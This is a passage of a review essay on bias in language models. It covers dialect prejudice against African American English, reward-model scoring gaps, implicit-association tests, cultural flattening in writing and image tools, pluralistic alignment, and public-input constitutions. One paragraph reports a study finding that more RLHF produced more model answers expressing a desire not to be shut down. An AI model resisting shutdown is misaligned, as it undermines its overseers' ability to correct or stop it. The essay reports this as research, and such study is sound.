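If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.2% after the AAE version and 0.1% after the standard one, the result is ln 2, or about 0.69. Probabilities of 20% and 10% would give the same result. The measure therefore shows which dialect the model associates more strongly with a word, but not how often a user would see an insult.

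Hofmann and colleagues tested five families of models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and all five associated African American English mainly with negative adjectives. GPT-4's top five were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". The researchers also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and concluded that a general bias against dialects or nonstandard writing could not explain the results.

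They compared these adjectives with those Americans had chosen to describe Black people in a series of studies between 1933 and 2012. The models' associations were more negative than those in any of the human studies, including the one from 1933. This is the paper's most quoted claim, but the two kinds of test differed. People in the human studies openly described a named group, while the models associated adjectives with the writers of tweets. People might also have given harsher answers on the same covert test than they gave openly.

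The researchers then asked the models to match the writers to occupations. The models linked AAE speakers least with jobs that require a degree, such as professor, psychologist and economist, and most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard. The strength of a job's association with AAE accounted for about 19% of the variation in job prestige.

In a hypothetical trial where the defendant's tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in African American English (AAE) and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the prompt said the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose the death penalty over life in prison 27.7% of the time for AAE and 22.8% for standard English.

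### What human feedback changed

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which was trained with it, to see whether preference training helps. Their preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, lists the adjectives that each model associated most strongly with African Americans or with African American English (AAE).

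| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asked about African Americans | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic |
| Shown text in AAE | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |

On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), the overt adjectives improved from about −0.2 to 1.0, while the covert ones barely changed, from −1.1 to −1.0.

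Hofmann and colleagues correctly conclude that human feedback widens the gap between overt and covert prejudice, but the gap widened because the overt answers improved. They also write that models trained with human feedback show stronger covert prejudice, which their test does not establish. The measured strength rose from 0.153 to 0.187, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.3). They also compared only one model trained with human feedback to one trained without it, and the version of GPT-3.5 they used had a newer base model as well as human feedback. The experiment is therefore good evidence that this round of training failed to remove covert prejudice, but weak evidence that preference training makes it worse.

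### Newer models and other dialects

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, repeated the test with Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model, using the same 2,019 pairs of tweets. Each model rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. When the models rated each tweet separately, all three gave the standard English versions better scores on nearly every trait. The effect size was between 0.59 and 0.69 for "articulate" and below 0.2 for "determined".

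These effect sizes divide the average gap between the two versions by how much the gap varies from pair to pair, so a small gap that appears in almost every pair can produce a large effect size. The largest effects were also for articulation, incoherence and lack of sophistication, which describe the writing at least as much as the writer. The standard English versions were translations written by paid workers and were probably tidier than spontaneous tweets. Tidier writing is a weaker explanation for the gaps on traits like laziness and stupidity.

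The gaps usually grew when a model saw both versions at once, although not consistently across other versions of Llama. DeepSeek-V3's average effect size rose by about 52%. The increase is worrying for uses such as shortlisting applicants, where a model compares people directly.

Kondapally and colleagues also told the models which dialect each tweet was in. Contrary to Hofmann and colleagues, they report that this made the bias worse, but their detailed results are more mixed. Labels reduced the gaps for Llama and DeepSeek-V3 when the models rated tweets separately, but increased them for DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT-4 model when the models compared tweets side by side. The tests also differed. Hofmann and colleagues asked the models what African Americans are like, a question that developers have an obvious reason to train for, while Kondapally and colleagues put a dialect label on a tweet.

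AAE differs from standard American English in both prestige and the race people associate with it, so a penalty could come from either. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tried to separate the two by adding Nigerian Standard English, which has official prestige, and Nigerian Pidgin, which many people dismiss as broken English. They took 260 pairs of sentences in AAE and standard American English from an existing collection of tweets, added versions in both Nigerian varieties, and asked ten open models to judge the speaker as a tenant, a neighbor or a roommate.

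All ten models associated AAE and Pidgin with more negative adjectives than standard American English, and Pidgin generally did worst. Nigerian Standard English did better than American English when the models screened tenants, but worse as the relationship became more personal. Prestige therefore seems to help speakers in formal settings but not to protect them fully in private ones. A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences and two native speakers checked them, so the results partly depend on how well that model reproduced the dialects.

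Kondapally and colleagues tested three models from 2024. Their results show that the prejudice persisted beyond the models in the original study, but not whether the leading models of late 2026 still have it.

### Reward models and African American English

If reward models give AAE lower scores, preference training could make the problem worse. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with two answers, one known to be better. They translated the prompts and answers into AAE using grammar and spelling rules that AAE speakers had checked, then tested whether the models still scored the better answer higher.

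Accuracy fell for every model, from about 78% to 74% on average. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. In one case, a user asked for their partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored a refusal higher when the exchange was in standard English, but scored an answer that gave out the PIN higher when it was in AAE. The researchers suggest that accuracy fell partly because preference datasets contain little AAE. Annotators' judgments of AAE tweets also depend on how much context they have, so collecting more comparisons might not be enough.

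Mire and colleagues also compared the scores the same answer received in each dialect. With the translated answers, all 17 models favored standard English, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03. With 2,365 pairs that included AAE as people had written or spoken it, six models significantly favored standard English, nine significantly favored AAE, and two showed no clear preference.

Neither test is ideal. AAE speakers had rated some of the translation rules only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so the reward models may have given the translations lower scores because they sounded odd. The human texts were mostly tweets rather than answers to a question, so they were unlike the text reward models normally score. The evidence for the loss of accuracy is stronger, though clumsy translation could explain part of that too. It is still unclear whether reward models score AAE lower when it is written as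 people actually use it.

The researchers found that reward models also favored replies in standard English when the user wrote in AAE, and described this as steering the conversation toward White mainstream English. But this test used the same translated answers, so it has the same weakness. The preference might also make little difference in training, because a reward model affects only the kinds of answers the language model already writes, and most models probably write very little AAE.

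### Associations in models that pass bias tests

In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for hidden associations beyond dialect. (The psychologist Xuechunzi Bai is not the Bai of Anthropic's annotator papers.) They started by noting that GPT-4 did very well on existing bias tests. When a question didn't give enough information to answer, such as which of two unemployed people hadn't worked hard enough, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time.

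Their own test adapts the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people pair words with social groups. A model can't take a reaction-time test in any useful sense, so they gave it a list of words and told it to write one of two group labels next to each. For the labels "girl" and "boy" and a list of school subjects, the score is

bias = (share of "girl" labels on humanities subjects) + (share of "boy" labels on science subjects) − 1

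A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means a perfect match with the stereotype. In one typical reply, GPT-4 put "girl" next to five humanities subjects and two sciences, and "boy" next to five sciences and two humanities subjects. The score for this reply is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43.

Bai and colleagues tested eight models for 21 stereotypes and found significant bias for 19 of them. The strongest biases involved race. When the labels were "black" and "white", GPT-4 put "white" next to all eight pleasant words and "black" next to all eight unpleasant ones. But those labels are also colors, and English has long used "black" for bad things. The association was weaker with African and Arab names, and there was none with Asian or Hispanic names. Names are better evidence about groups of people, so the result for "black" and "white" probably overstates the racial bias.

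The test has since given similar results in medicine. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* reports an average score of 0.38 on medical topics, with race highest at 0.61. GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model scored about twice as high as a very small Qwen model, so greater ability did not lower the scores.

A word association might just reflect which words appear together in text. *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep* notes that in large collections of English text, African American names already appear with negative words more often than European American names do. A model that predicts text well has to learn this pattern, but the pattern may never affect its decisions. Bai and colleagues therefore also gave the models decisions to make. For example, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a Black and a White job candidate, then recommended one for an executive post and the other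 for a secretarial post. It was more likely to recommend the White candidate as the executive. These decision biases were weaker than the word associations, but they also appeared for 19 of the 21 stereotypes.

In GPT-4, each one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. But the model did both tasks in the same prompt, so it may have been staying consistent with the list it had just written. The correlation would be more convincing if the tasks had been in separate conversations.

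### How a score can improve while the association stays

Preference training changes a model most directly on prompts like the ones annotators saw. In an example with invented numbers, a starting model is three times as likely to output "lazy" as "brilliant", both when a question names Black Americans and when the prompt quotes a tweet in AAE. Annotators see answers to the question and reject the insult, so the reward model learns to score "brilliant" half a point higher than "lazy" on that question. With a drift penalty of β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds in favor of "brilliant" by e^(0.5/0.1), or about 148, and the chance of "lazy" as an answer to the question falls from 75% to about 2%.

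No annotator compared answers about the tweet. If the reward model gives the two words the same score there, the chance of "lazy" stays at 75%. Training would then look almost completely successful on a bias test that names race, even though a matched guise test would show no change.

In real training, a model uses the same parameters for both prompts, so a lesson about one could carry over to the other. Comparing GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 suggests that little carried over. Hofmann and colleagues point out that common preference datasets contained no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. Developers also filter openly racist text out of the training data, but nobody had a comparable filter for dialect prejudice. Abdullah and Orji cite a 2026 experiment by Himelstein and colleagues on ten models, which found that biased preferences were still detectable in the models'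 internal activity where alignment training had suppressed them in the output.

A model can also learn the format of a bias test. Many tests name two groups and offer "not enough information" as an answer. A model that learns to choose that answer whenever it sees this format will get an excellent score, but it has learned nothing about whom to recommend for the executive post, where that answer isn't available.

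The obvious remedy is to train directly on the hidden cases. Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to give both versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the standard English one. This reduced the gap between the two versions for about half of the traits when the model rated tweets separately, but worked less reliably when it compared them side by side. *Implicit Bias in LLMs*, a survey by Lin and Li (2025), describes research on reducing such biases as still limited.

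It isn't clear that developers should try to remove the association entirely. Bai and colleagues note that a model with no implicit bias might be unable to recognize a stereotype, which would make it useless for moderating content or explaining why a joke is offensive. A more sensible goal is a model that can recognize the stereotype but doesn't use it to judge people.

### Erasure in writing suggestions

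Erasure is harder to measure than stereotyping because it consists of what a model leaves out. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) studied it in a controlled experiment, reported in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. Sixty Indians and 58 Americans wrote short texts in English about their favorite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. A randomly chosen group got autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

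The researchers measured how similar the texts were on a scale where identical texts score 1. The average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. To find out whose writing had changed more, the researchers compared texts written with suggestions to texts written without them by people from the other country. Suggestions moved Indian writing toward unassisted American writing (effect size 0.22) more than they moved American writing toward unassisted Indian writing (0.12). A classifier correctly identified a writer's country 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them. For the email to the boss, which didn't ask about culture, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%.

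The model wrote about 53% of the text in the Indian participants' assisted essays, compared with 42% in the Americans', so it had more scope to change the Indians' writing. This may explain part of the difference in direction. The significance tests treat thousands of pairs of essays as independent, although they came from only 118 people, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

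The essays illustrate the effect. An Indian participant who wrote about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. One who had suggestions wrote about sweets, gifts and a time "filled with happiness and warmth", which could describe almost any holiday. Another participant without suggestions explained how to make biryani in the Malabar style, while one with suggestions praised its "rich flavors and spices".

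There is little evidence that suggestions changed people's choices. The model's first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas, but only 5 of 36 Indians with suggestions chose it, compared with 3 of 24 without. The paper's claim that Americans gained more efficiency holds only for the benefit per accepted suggestion. Overall, suggestions cut writing time by 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans.

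### Image systems that rewrite the prompt

In many commercial image generators, a language model rewrites the user's request, usually without notifying the user, and the image model works from the new version. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, audited this step in DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5. They submitted each of 280 everyday subjects, such as "a living room", in English with no location and then for 31 combinations of language and place.

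Adding "in the United States" changed the rewritten prompt least in all three systems, which suggests that the United States is close to their default. The United Kingdom came second and Germany third. The comparison favored English prompts, because the version with no location was also in English, but Germany still ranked ahead of Australia and India, whose prompts were in English.

Urman and colleagues also measured flattening, where the rewriting step adds the same few words whatever the subject. Their score averages the share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive to a place and the share of the 280 prompts that contain at least one of that place's ten most distinctive words. For Switzerland and the Nordic countries, only 15 to 22% of the vocabulary was distinctive, but at least one of the top ten words appeared in 77 to 96% of the prompts. The systems added snow for Finland, including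 in prompts about advertising and politics, chalets for Switzerland, pyramids and sphinxes for Egypt, and sombreros and cacti for Mexico.

The paper's abstract emphasizes non-Western cultures, but two of the most flattened regions are rich and European. Distance from an American default fits the results better than a division between the West and everyone else. Regions with the same score can also be harmed in very different ways. Portraying Finland with too much snow is a minor annoyance to most Finns, while portraying Egypt only through its pharaohs leaves out the people who live there now.

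To test whether the rewriting caused the stereotypes in the images, the researchers gave original and rewritten prompts to two image models that have no rewriting step. Kangaroos and the outback became distinctive of Australia, and pubs and cobblestones of Britain, only with the rewritten prompts. India was a partial exception because the image models also produced bindis and dhotis from the original prompts. The experiment covered four English-speaking countries and one company's rewriting step, with a smaller follow-up on Switzerland. In the commercial systems, 33 to 46% of the images' distinctive features had already appeared in the rewritten prompts, so the image models probably contributed a good deal themselves.

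A developer could therefore balance its pool of annotators and retrain its image model, and still sell a product that adds a chalet to every picture of a Swiss street. An audit of the image model alone would miss this stereotyping.

### When a skewed output harms somebody

Blodgett and colleagues ask who is harmed, and how, and the answer differs across these studies. The flattened images and Diwali essays are representational harms in themselves because people see them. But if GPT-4 gives "suspicious" a higher probability after a tweet in AAE and never writes the word, it has not yet demeaned anyone. Harm then depends on somebody using the model to make a decision, or on the association affecting how the model treats the user.

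No court sentences people based on a single tweet, so the murder trial experiment shows the direction of the model's bias, not a likely event. Abdullah and Orji similarly say that they did not study actual housing decisions. The bias also depends on how a company uses the model. When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 about one person at a time instead of making it choose between two, the bias shrank considerably. GPT-4 approved of women studying science 91% of the time and humanities 100% of the time.

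Hiring is the most plausible route to serious harm, because interviewing only the top scorers magnifies small gaps in scores. Suppose half of the applicants write in a stigmatized dialect, and a model marks them down by 0.3 standard deviations. Suppose also that the two groups are equally qualified, scores follow a bell curve, and the employer interviews the top 10%. About 12.6% of the other applicants would get an interview, compared with 7.4% of the dialect speakers. The penalty would be hard to notice in any one application. But the example assumes that applicants use the dialect in their applications, and many people who speak AAE at home write to employers in standard English.

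That switching is itself a burden. Mire and colleagues cite interviews in which AAE speakers said they were frustrated by changing how they speak to get better results from voice assistants and chatbots. But a chatbot that answers in AAE may not be the remedy. In another study they cite, AAE speakers rated such a chatbot as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. A developer who trained reward models to favor replies in AAE without consulting AAE speakers could easily make the product worse for them.

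## Which critiques alignment research took up and which it left

Alignment researchers have mostly taken up the critiques that they could turn into a measurement or a training method. They now have many ways to measure whose opinions a model expresses and several methods for training a model on more than one set of values. Very little of this work has demonstrably changed a widely used model. Researchers have done much less about annotators' working conditions and who decides what gets built.

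### A test for adoption

A paper can mention a critique in its introduction and then ignore it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that each community may invoke the other's concerns as rhetorical cover without changing its own methods or priorities. It therefore helps to distinguish four levels of response to a critique, from lowest to highest. At the first, alignment researchers name the problem. At the second, they measure it. At the third, someone shows that a method reduces it, at least in an experiment. At the fourth, a developer changes a model that people use.

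Where the idea came from is a separate question. An alignment paper that cites an earlier critique for the point counts as borrowing, while one that reaches the same point from a problem of its own, without the citation, looks like independent discovery. Citations are imperfect evidence, because people cite work they read after having an idea and pick up ideas from arguments they never cite.

The years below mark clear early examples, not necessarily the first ones.

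| Critique | Named | Measured | Given a method | Changed a deployed model | Origin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrepresentative annotators | 2022 | 2020 | 2023 | Slightly, 2024 | Unclear at first, later borrowed |
| Averaged disagreement | 2022 | 2023 | 2023 | No public evidence | Mostly borrowed |
| Cultural and political skew | 2022 | 2022 | 2023 | Tried, without clear success | Both |
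| Stereotyping | 2022 | 2022 | 2023 | Apparently, for open stereotypes | Borrowed |
| Annotators' working conditions | 2022 | 2022 | Basic safeguards only | Does not apply | Borrowed, partly from journalists |
| Power to decide what is built | 2023 | No | No | No | Partly independent |

The levels don't always come in order. OpenAI surveyed its annotators in 2020, two years before the InstructGPT paper discussed whom the company was aligning its models to.

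### Political views as a side effect of RLHF

In December 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They had a language model write large numbers of test items, such as statements that a person with a given political view would agree with, and paid people to check samples. They then used the items to test models that differed in size and amount of RLHF. More RLHF led to stronger political views on gun rights and immigration, and to more answers that expressed a desire not to be shut down.

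Perez and colleagues presented the political result alongside the shutdown result, as a case where more training made a model worse. A fairness researcher would probably have treated the political result as evidence about whose judgments the model had learned. The finding looks mostly like an independent discovery, made public about three months before Santurkar and colleagues published their comparison with American opinion polls. But the paper did borrow Winogender, a 2018 test for gender stereotypes about occupations, and included a larger, model-written version of it.

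The two lines of work soon merged. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) cites Perez and Santurkar together for the claim that RLHF models favor particular political ideologies. The paper has 32 authors, many of them alignment researchers. It calls a problem "tractable" if better practice could address it within RLHF, and "fundamental" if solving it would require a method that is no longer RLHF.

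The paper classifies finding representative annotators and dealing with annotators who hold harmful views as tractable problems, but representing a diverse society with a single reward function as a fundamental one. The care-home example fits that division, since a perfectly representative pool of annotators still left 40% of people with a model that almost never gave their answer. The paper also classifies biases from pretraining as tractable. Christian and colleagues later found that around 100,000 comparisons did not fully remove the differences that reward models inherit from their base models, so correcting these biases may still take a lot of comparison data.

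Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI selected annotators for agreement with its researchers and call this "a clear selection effect", but say the exact cause of ChatGPT's political lean is unknown. They think no way of combining judgments can align one system with groups who hold conflicting views. They point out that democracies have the same difficulty, and that people still tend to find them more acceptable than the alternatives. They suggest studying RLHF as a voting system and asking whether its way of combining preferences is acceptable.

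The paper explicitly borrows both points. It cites Prabhakaran and colleagues (2021), who study disagreement among annotators, for the point that majorities win out over underrepresented groups. It cites Dobbe and colleagues (2021), who treat AI development as a sociotechnical problem, for the point about conflicting groups.

The paper also lists what companies should disclose to the public, or at least to auditors, including how they selected and trained annotators, how they chose the examples, and whether the reward model treats disagreement as noise. With those details, outsiders could examine a current model as closely as they can examine InstructGPT.

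### What "pluralistic" came to mean

Critics had complained that preference training averages people's values, but engineers needed a more specific goal than "don't average." *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) proposed three.

An Overton pluralistic model gives every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that the public finds acceptable. Asked about the care home, the model would explain both A, that children owe their parents care at home, and B, that the choice belongs to the family. A steerably pluralistic model gives the answer that fits a specified perspective, so a user who asks for a traditional view gets A. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

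These goals can conflict, and each requires someone to make a choice. For Overton pluralism, someone must decide which answers are reasonable, and deciding badly produces false balance. Steerable pluralism requires a developer to decide which perspectives to allow, and broad labels for them invite stereotyping. Distributional pluralism requires choosing a target population, and the model will also repeat that population's prejudices.

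Sorensen and colleagues suspected that standard training reduces distributional pluralism, so they compared models before and after tuning. They measured the distance between each model's answers and people's answers to the same survey, with 0 meaning identical. For Americans, the distance rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma and from 0.37 to 0.53 for the larger of two Llama 2 models. The distance hardly changed for GPT-3, and its answers to a personality questionnaire were closer to people's after tuning.

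The paper presents this as a result about alignment techniques in general, but two of the tuned models, Alpaca and Tülu, had gone through only SFT, with no training on comparisons. Tülu's distance from Americans was still 0.52, compared with 0.38 for its base model, which agrees with the other evidence that SFT changes a model's expressed values a great deal. Like the OpinionQA score, this distance measure tends to favor base models.

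The roadmap cites the critics' work, including jury learning and the research behind the DICES safety ratings, and it also cites the feminist theorists Donna Haraway and Kimberlé Crenshaw. But most of its authors were language researchers at American universities and the Allen Institute for AI who had not come to alignment through existential risk. Some of the apparent influence of the critiques on alignment research may therefore come from researchers who already knew the critiques and began to call their own work "alignment".

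The roadmap also rejects Santurkar and colleagues' warning against optimizing for survey scores and argues that developers should often try to raise those scores. By May 2026, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) described OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA as widely used benchmarks for distributional alignment, so most of the field seems to have ignored the warning.

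Training methods followed. An early system for Overton pluralism, by Feng and colleagues (2024), combined a language model with several community-specific models and needed another model to summarize their views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to produce the range of views by itself. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (October 2026) lists sampling, aggregation and generalization among the persistent problems. It recommends that researchers state whether the judgments that define success are those of a whole population, a country or a smaller group.

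It is hard to tell whether any of this has reached users. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* repeats the argument that Overton pluralism is compatible with ordinary training, because long chatbot answers tend to include a few perspectives anyway. A chatbot may present several perspectives because of the roadmap, or only because annotators like thorough answers.

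### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) approached the question in *Utility Engineering* from the perspective of catastrophic risk. Several of them, including the senior author, Dan Hendrycks, were at the Center for AI Safety, which works mainly on such risks. They wanted to know whether a model's preferences are a scattered set of biases or fit together like those of an agent with goals.

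They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid impact, and made 23 models choose between pairs of them. They asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers. They then fitted a model in which each event has an average value μ and a spread σ, so that

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. This is close to the Bradley–Terry formula for reward models, but here the AI makes the choices. Larger models fitted the formula better. They also rarely contradicted themselves by preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, which happened in under 1% of cases for the largest models.

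To compare lives, the researchers asked about different numbers of people from different countries and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a · ln(N) + b

N is the number of people. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e^(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference between their values of b. GPT-4o's rate was roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. If a is the same for both countries, changing the nationality shifted the model's choice about as much as multiplying the number of people by ten. A model whose choices depend little on the number of people has a small a, so even a slight national preference will produce an extreme rate. The experiment also did not offer a "no preference" option, which GPT-4o chose when Khan and colleagues included it.

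The same method, applied to 150 US policy proposals, placed most models close together on the political left. The researchers compared the models with politicians but used a Llama model to simulate the politicians' preferences, so the placements depend partly on those simulations.

As a remedy, Mazeika and colleagues tried to give a model the values of a citizens' assembly. They drew citizen profiles from US census data, had language models answer as those citizens, and fine-tuned a small Llama model on the results. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its political lean visibly shrank.

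A model simulated all the citizens in this assembly. Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographic details hardly help a model predict the judgments of people it hasn't seen, so the simulated citizens' views may mostly have reflected the model's assumptions. In Coyne's terms, a real assembly chosen from the public by lottery could claim some authority, but this one could at best supply rather weak evidence about what the public thinks.

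The paper cites some earlier studies of bias but neither OpinionQA nor GlobalOpinionQA, so it looks like the clearest case of independent discovery here. The researchers also reject the usual order of priorities, arguing that it is risky to postpone the question of which values an AI should hold, because models acquire values in training anyway.

### Giving annotators a real choice

*Value Drifts* found that ordinary comparisons rarely changed a model's stances, apparently because both answers usually expressed similar values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), by a team at Meta, found the same problem on a much larger scale. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people for the study, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, for things like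 travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four answers to each. Three answers deliberately expressed different values, for example one traditional, one secular and one balanced between the two. The fourth was an ordinary answer from a Llama model.

The researchers then gave 21 models the same requests. In English, nearly all the models' answers fell on the secular and self-expression side of the cultural map that Tao and colleagues also used, while people in all five countries were spread around the middle. By the paper's measure, the models matched only 41% of people's preferences, meaning the other 59% scored below every model on at least one of the two dimensions.

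The 41% is less certain than the direction of the gap. Each person saw only about seven requests on each dimension, if the two dimensions were equally common. Picking at random among the three designed answers would produce scores that vary by about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, so part of the spread among people is noise. The main analysis also left out every case in which someone chose the ordinary Llama answer. Neither problem explains why all the models were on the same side.

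As a result, annotators in preference training often can't express what they want. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers from one model in the usual way, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time. If a model writes four versions of B for the care-home question, an annotator who believes in A has no answer that reflects their view, however carefully the developer recruited annotators. When the team trained models on answers from PRISM, which came from 21 models, four common training methods all struggled to teach traditional or survival values.

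The researchers' fix was to tell a single model to write four answers that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with an answer stressing economic and physical security rose from 30% to 53%. Models then learned the neglected values better under all four training methods. But what counts as diverse now depends on the model, which may produce a caricature of the traditional view that few traditional people would choose.

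Meta used this approach to collect and release 233,319 comparisons from the five countries, 44% of them with explanations. The paper clearly borrows from earlier work, including the phrase "algorithmic monoculture", and cites the pluralism roadmap, Santurkar and colleagues, and Lazar and Nelson's complaint in *Science*. It offers a method and a large public dataset for responding to the critique, but doesn't report that Meta changed a product.

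### Asking the public

Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked about a thousand people how their models should behave. Anthropic did so first, in 2023, with the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the sample was roughly representative of US adults by age, gender, income and geography. Participants voted on rules for a chatbot through Polis, a website for large online discussions, and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

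Polis groups people by how they vote, and the researchers favored statements with support across the groups. They turned these statements into a "Public" constitution, then trained one model on it and another on Anthropic's "Standard" constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) reports that the Public model showed less bias on BBQ, a test of stereotypes in nine social categories, and did equally well in mathematics and general knowledge. Because only one model was trained on each constitution, it is hard to say whether the public's values or the wording of the principles made the difference.

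Choosing rules that everybody likes also leaves out the hard cases. A rule that a chatbot should be honest would be chosen, but a rule about what children owe their parents probably would not, so the developer or the judging model would still settle the care-home question.

According to the Claude 3 model card from March 2024, Anthropic added a principle from this project to Claude's constitution, encouraging respect for disability rights. This was a small change to a deployed model, and Anthropic published no test of its effect. In January 2026 the company released a much longer constitution, written mainly by its own staff instead of assembled from public votes.

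OpenAI's project started from its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each request on a sensitive topic and explained their choices. A third of the participants were in the United States, and all could read English. OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly over political, sexual and graphic content, and over criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

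The 80% is hard to interpret. If OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, random guessing would score 50%. OpenAI also acknowledges that GPT-5 had already learned from human preferences, so the model might have agreed with people nearly as often without reading the Spec. OpenAI could have tested this by having GPT-5 rank the answers again without the Spec in the prompt.

OpenAI tried using both a reasoning model and a human researcher to turn disagreements into new rules. The researcher noticed things the model missed, including that participants would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. After reviewing the proposals internally, OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and set some aside. It held back proposals on tailored political content and erotica, partly because participants had judged single answers without considering risks such as mass political persuasion.

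That may well have been sensible, but it means OpenAI kept the authority and treated what participants said as evidence. It didn't show participants the final proposals to check that it had understood their views. OpenAI lists legitimacy as an open concern and acknowledges that no single default will satisfy everyone.

The adopted changes were due to appear in the next version of the Spec. They change the instructions for released models, but OpenAI gave no comparison of a model's answers before and after the changes. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in collective alignment. Neither company appears to have let a public vote bind it on a question where it disagreed with the public.

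### Stereotypes, pay and power

The critique about stereotyping has probably changed deployed models more than any of the others. OpenAI ran existing stereotype tests on InstructGPT in 2022 and found no improvement over GPT-3. Hofmann and colleagues later found an improvement in GPT-3.5, but only in open stereotypes. Yet Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report that the safety papers they examined lack methods for understanding and reducing bias. Product and trust-and-safety teams may have done much of this work without publishing it as alignment research. They would have had a strong commercial reason to fix answers that would look bad if users shared them, and less reason to look for prejudice that few users would notice.

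Alignment researchers took up the part of the critique of annotators' pay that concerns data quality. Casper and colleagues list payment per example among the causes of bad feedback, because it encourages people to cut corners. They discuss the low wages of OpenAI's contractors in Kenya in a passage on governance, outside their list of problems with RLHF, and write there that companies should not systematically choose people for being cheap or available. Anthropic protected its red team with warnings and a choice of topics, but nobody seems to have developed these safeguards into a standard. AI feedback, the technical change that affected annotators most, reduced the need for their work but did nothing to help those who remained.

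The question of who decides what gets built has influenced alignment research the least, though some alignment researchers raised a version of it independently. In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 and said that decisions about such systems "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Many signatories feared losing control of AI. Gebru and three coauthors from an earlier paper on language models replied that the letter's talk of powerful digital minds distracted from what companies were already doing to people. Both groups wanted limits on the companies, but for different reasons.

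Participants in the public-input projects could say how a chatbot should behave, but not whether a company should build a more capable one. The Collective Intelligence Project partnered with Anthropic because written principles seemed to offer the public a direct way to steer a model. It still warns that "private defaults become global rules" and that usable leverage over AI remains limited.

### Two studies of the research literature

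Two studies have tried to measure how far apart the communities are. Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one community, but that 51.0% of authors with at least two papers have published mixed work. These figures seem to contradict each other because of how the study sorted papers.

The researchers began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. They classified papers that matched only safety terms as pure safety, those that matched only ethics terms as pure ethics, and the 9.5% that matched both as mixed. They also scored each author based on the terms in all of that author's papers.

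The paper describes the 83.1% as collaborations between people who work exclusively on one side, but its own scoring rules this out. Co-authors share the terms of any paper they write together, so a pure safety author could never have worked with a pure ethics author, and the figure for such authors would be 100%. The published percentages fit a network with only two kinds of author, so the researchers probably assigned mixed authors to the side they leaned toward. In that case the two figures are compatible, since most people work with others who lean the same way and about half have done some work on the other side.

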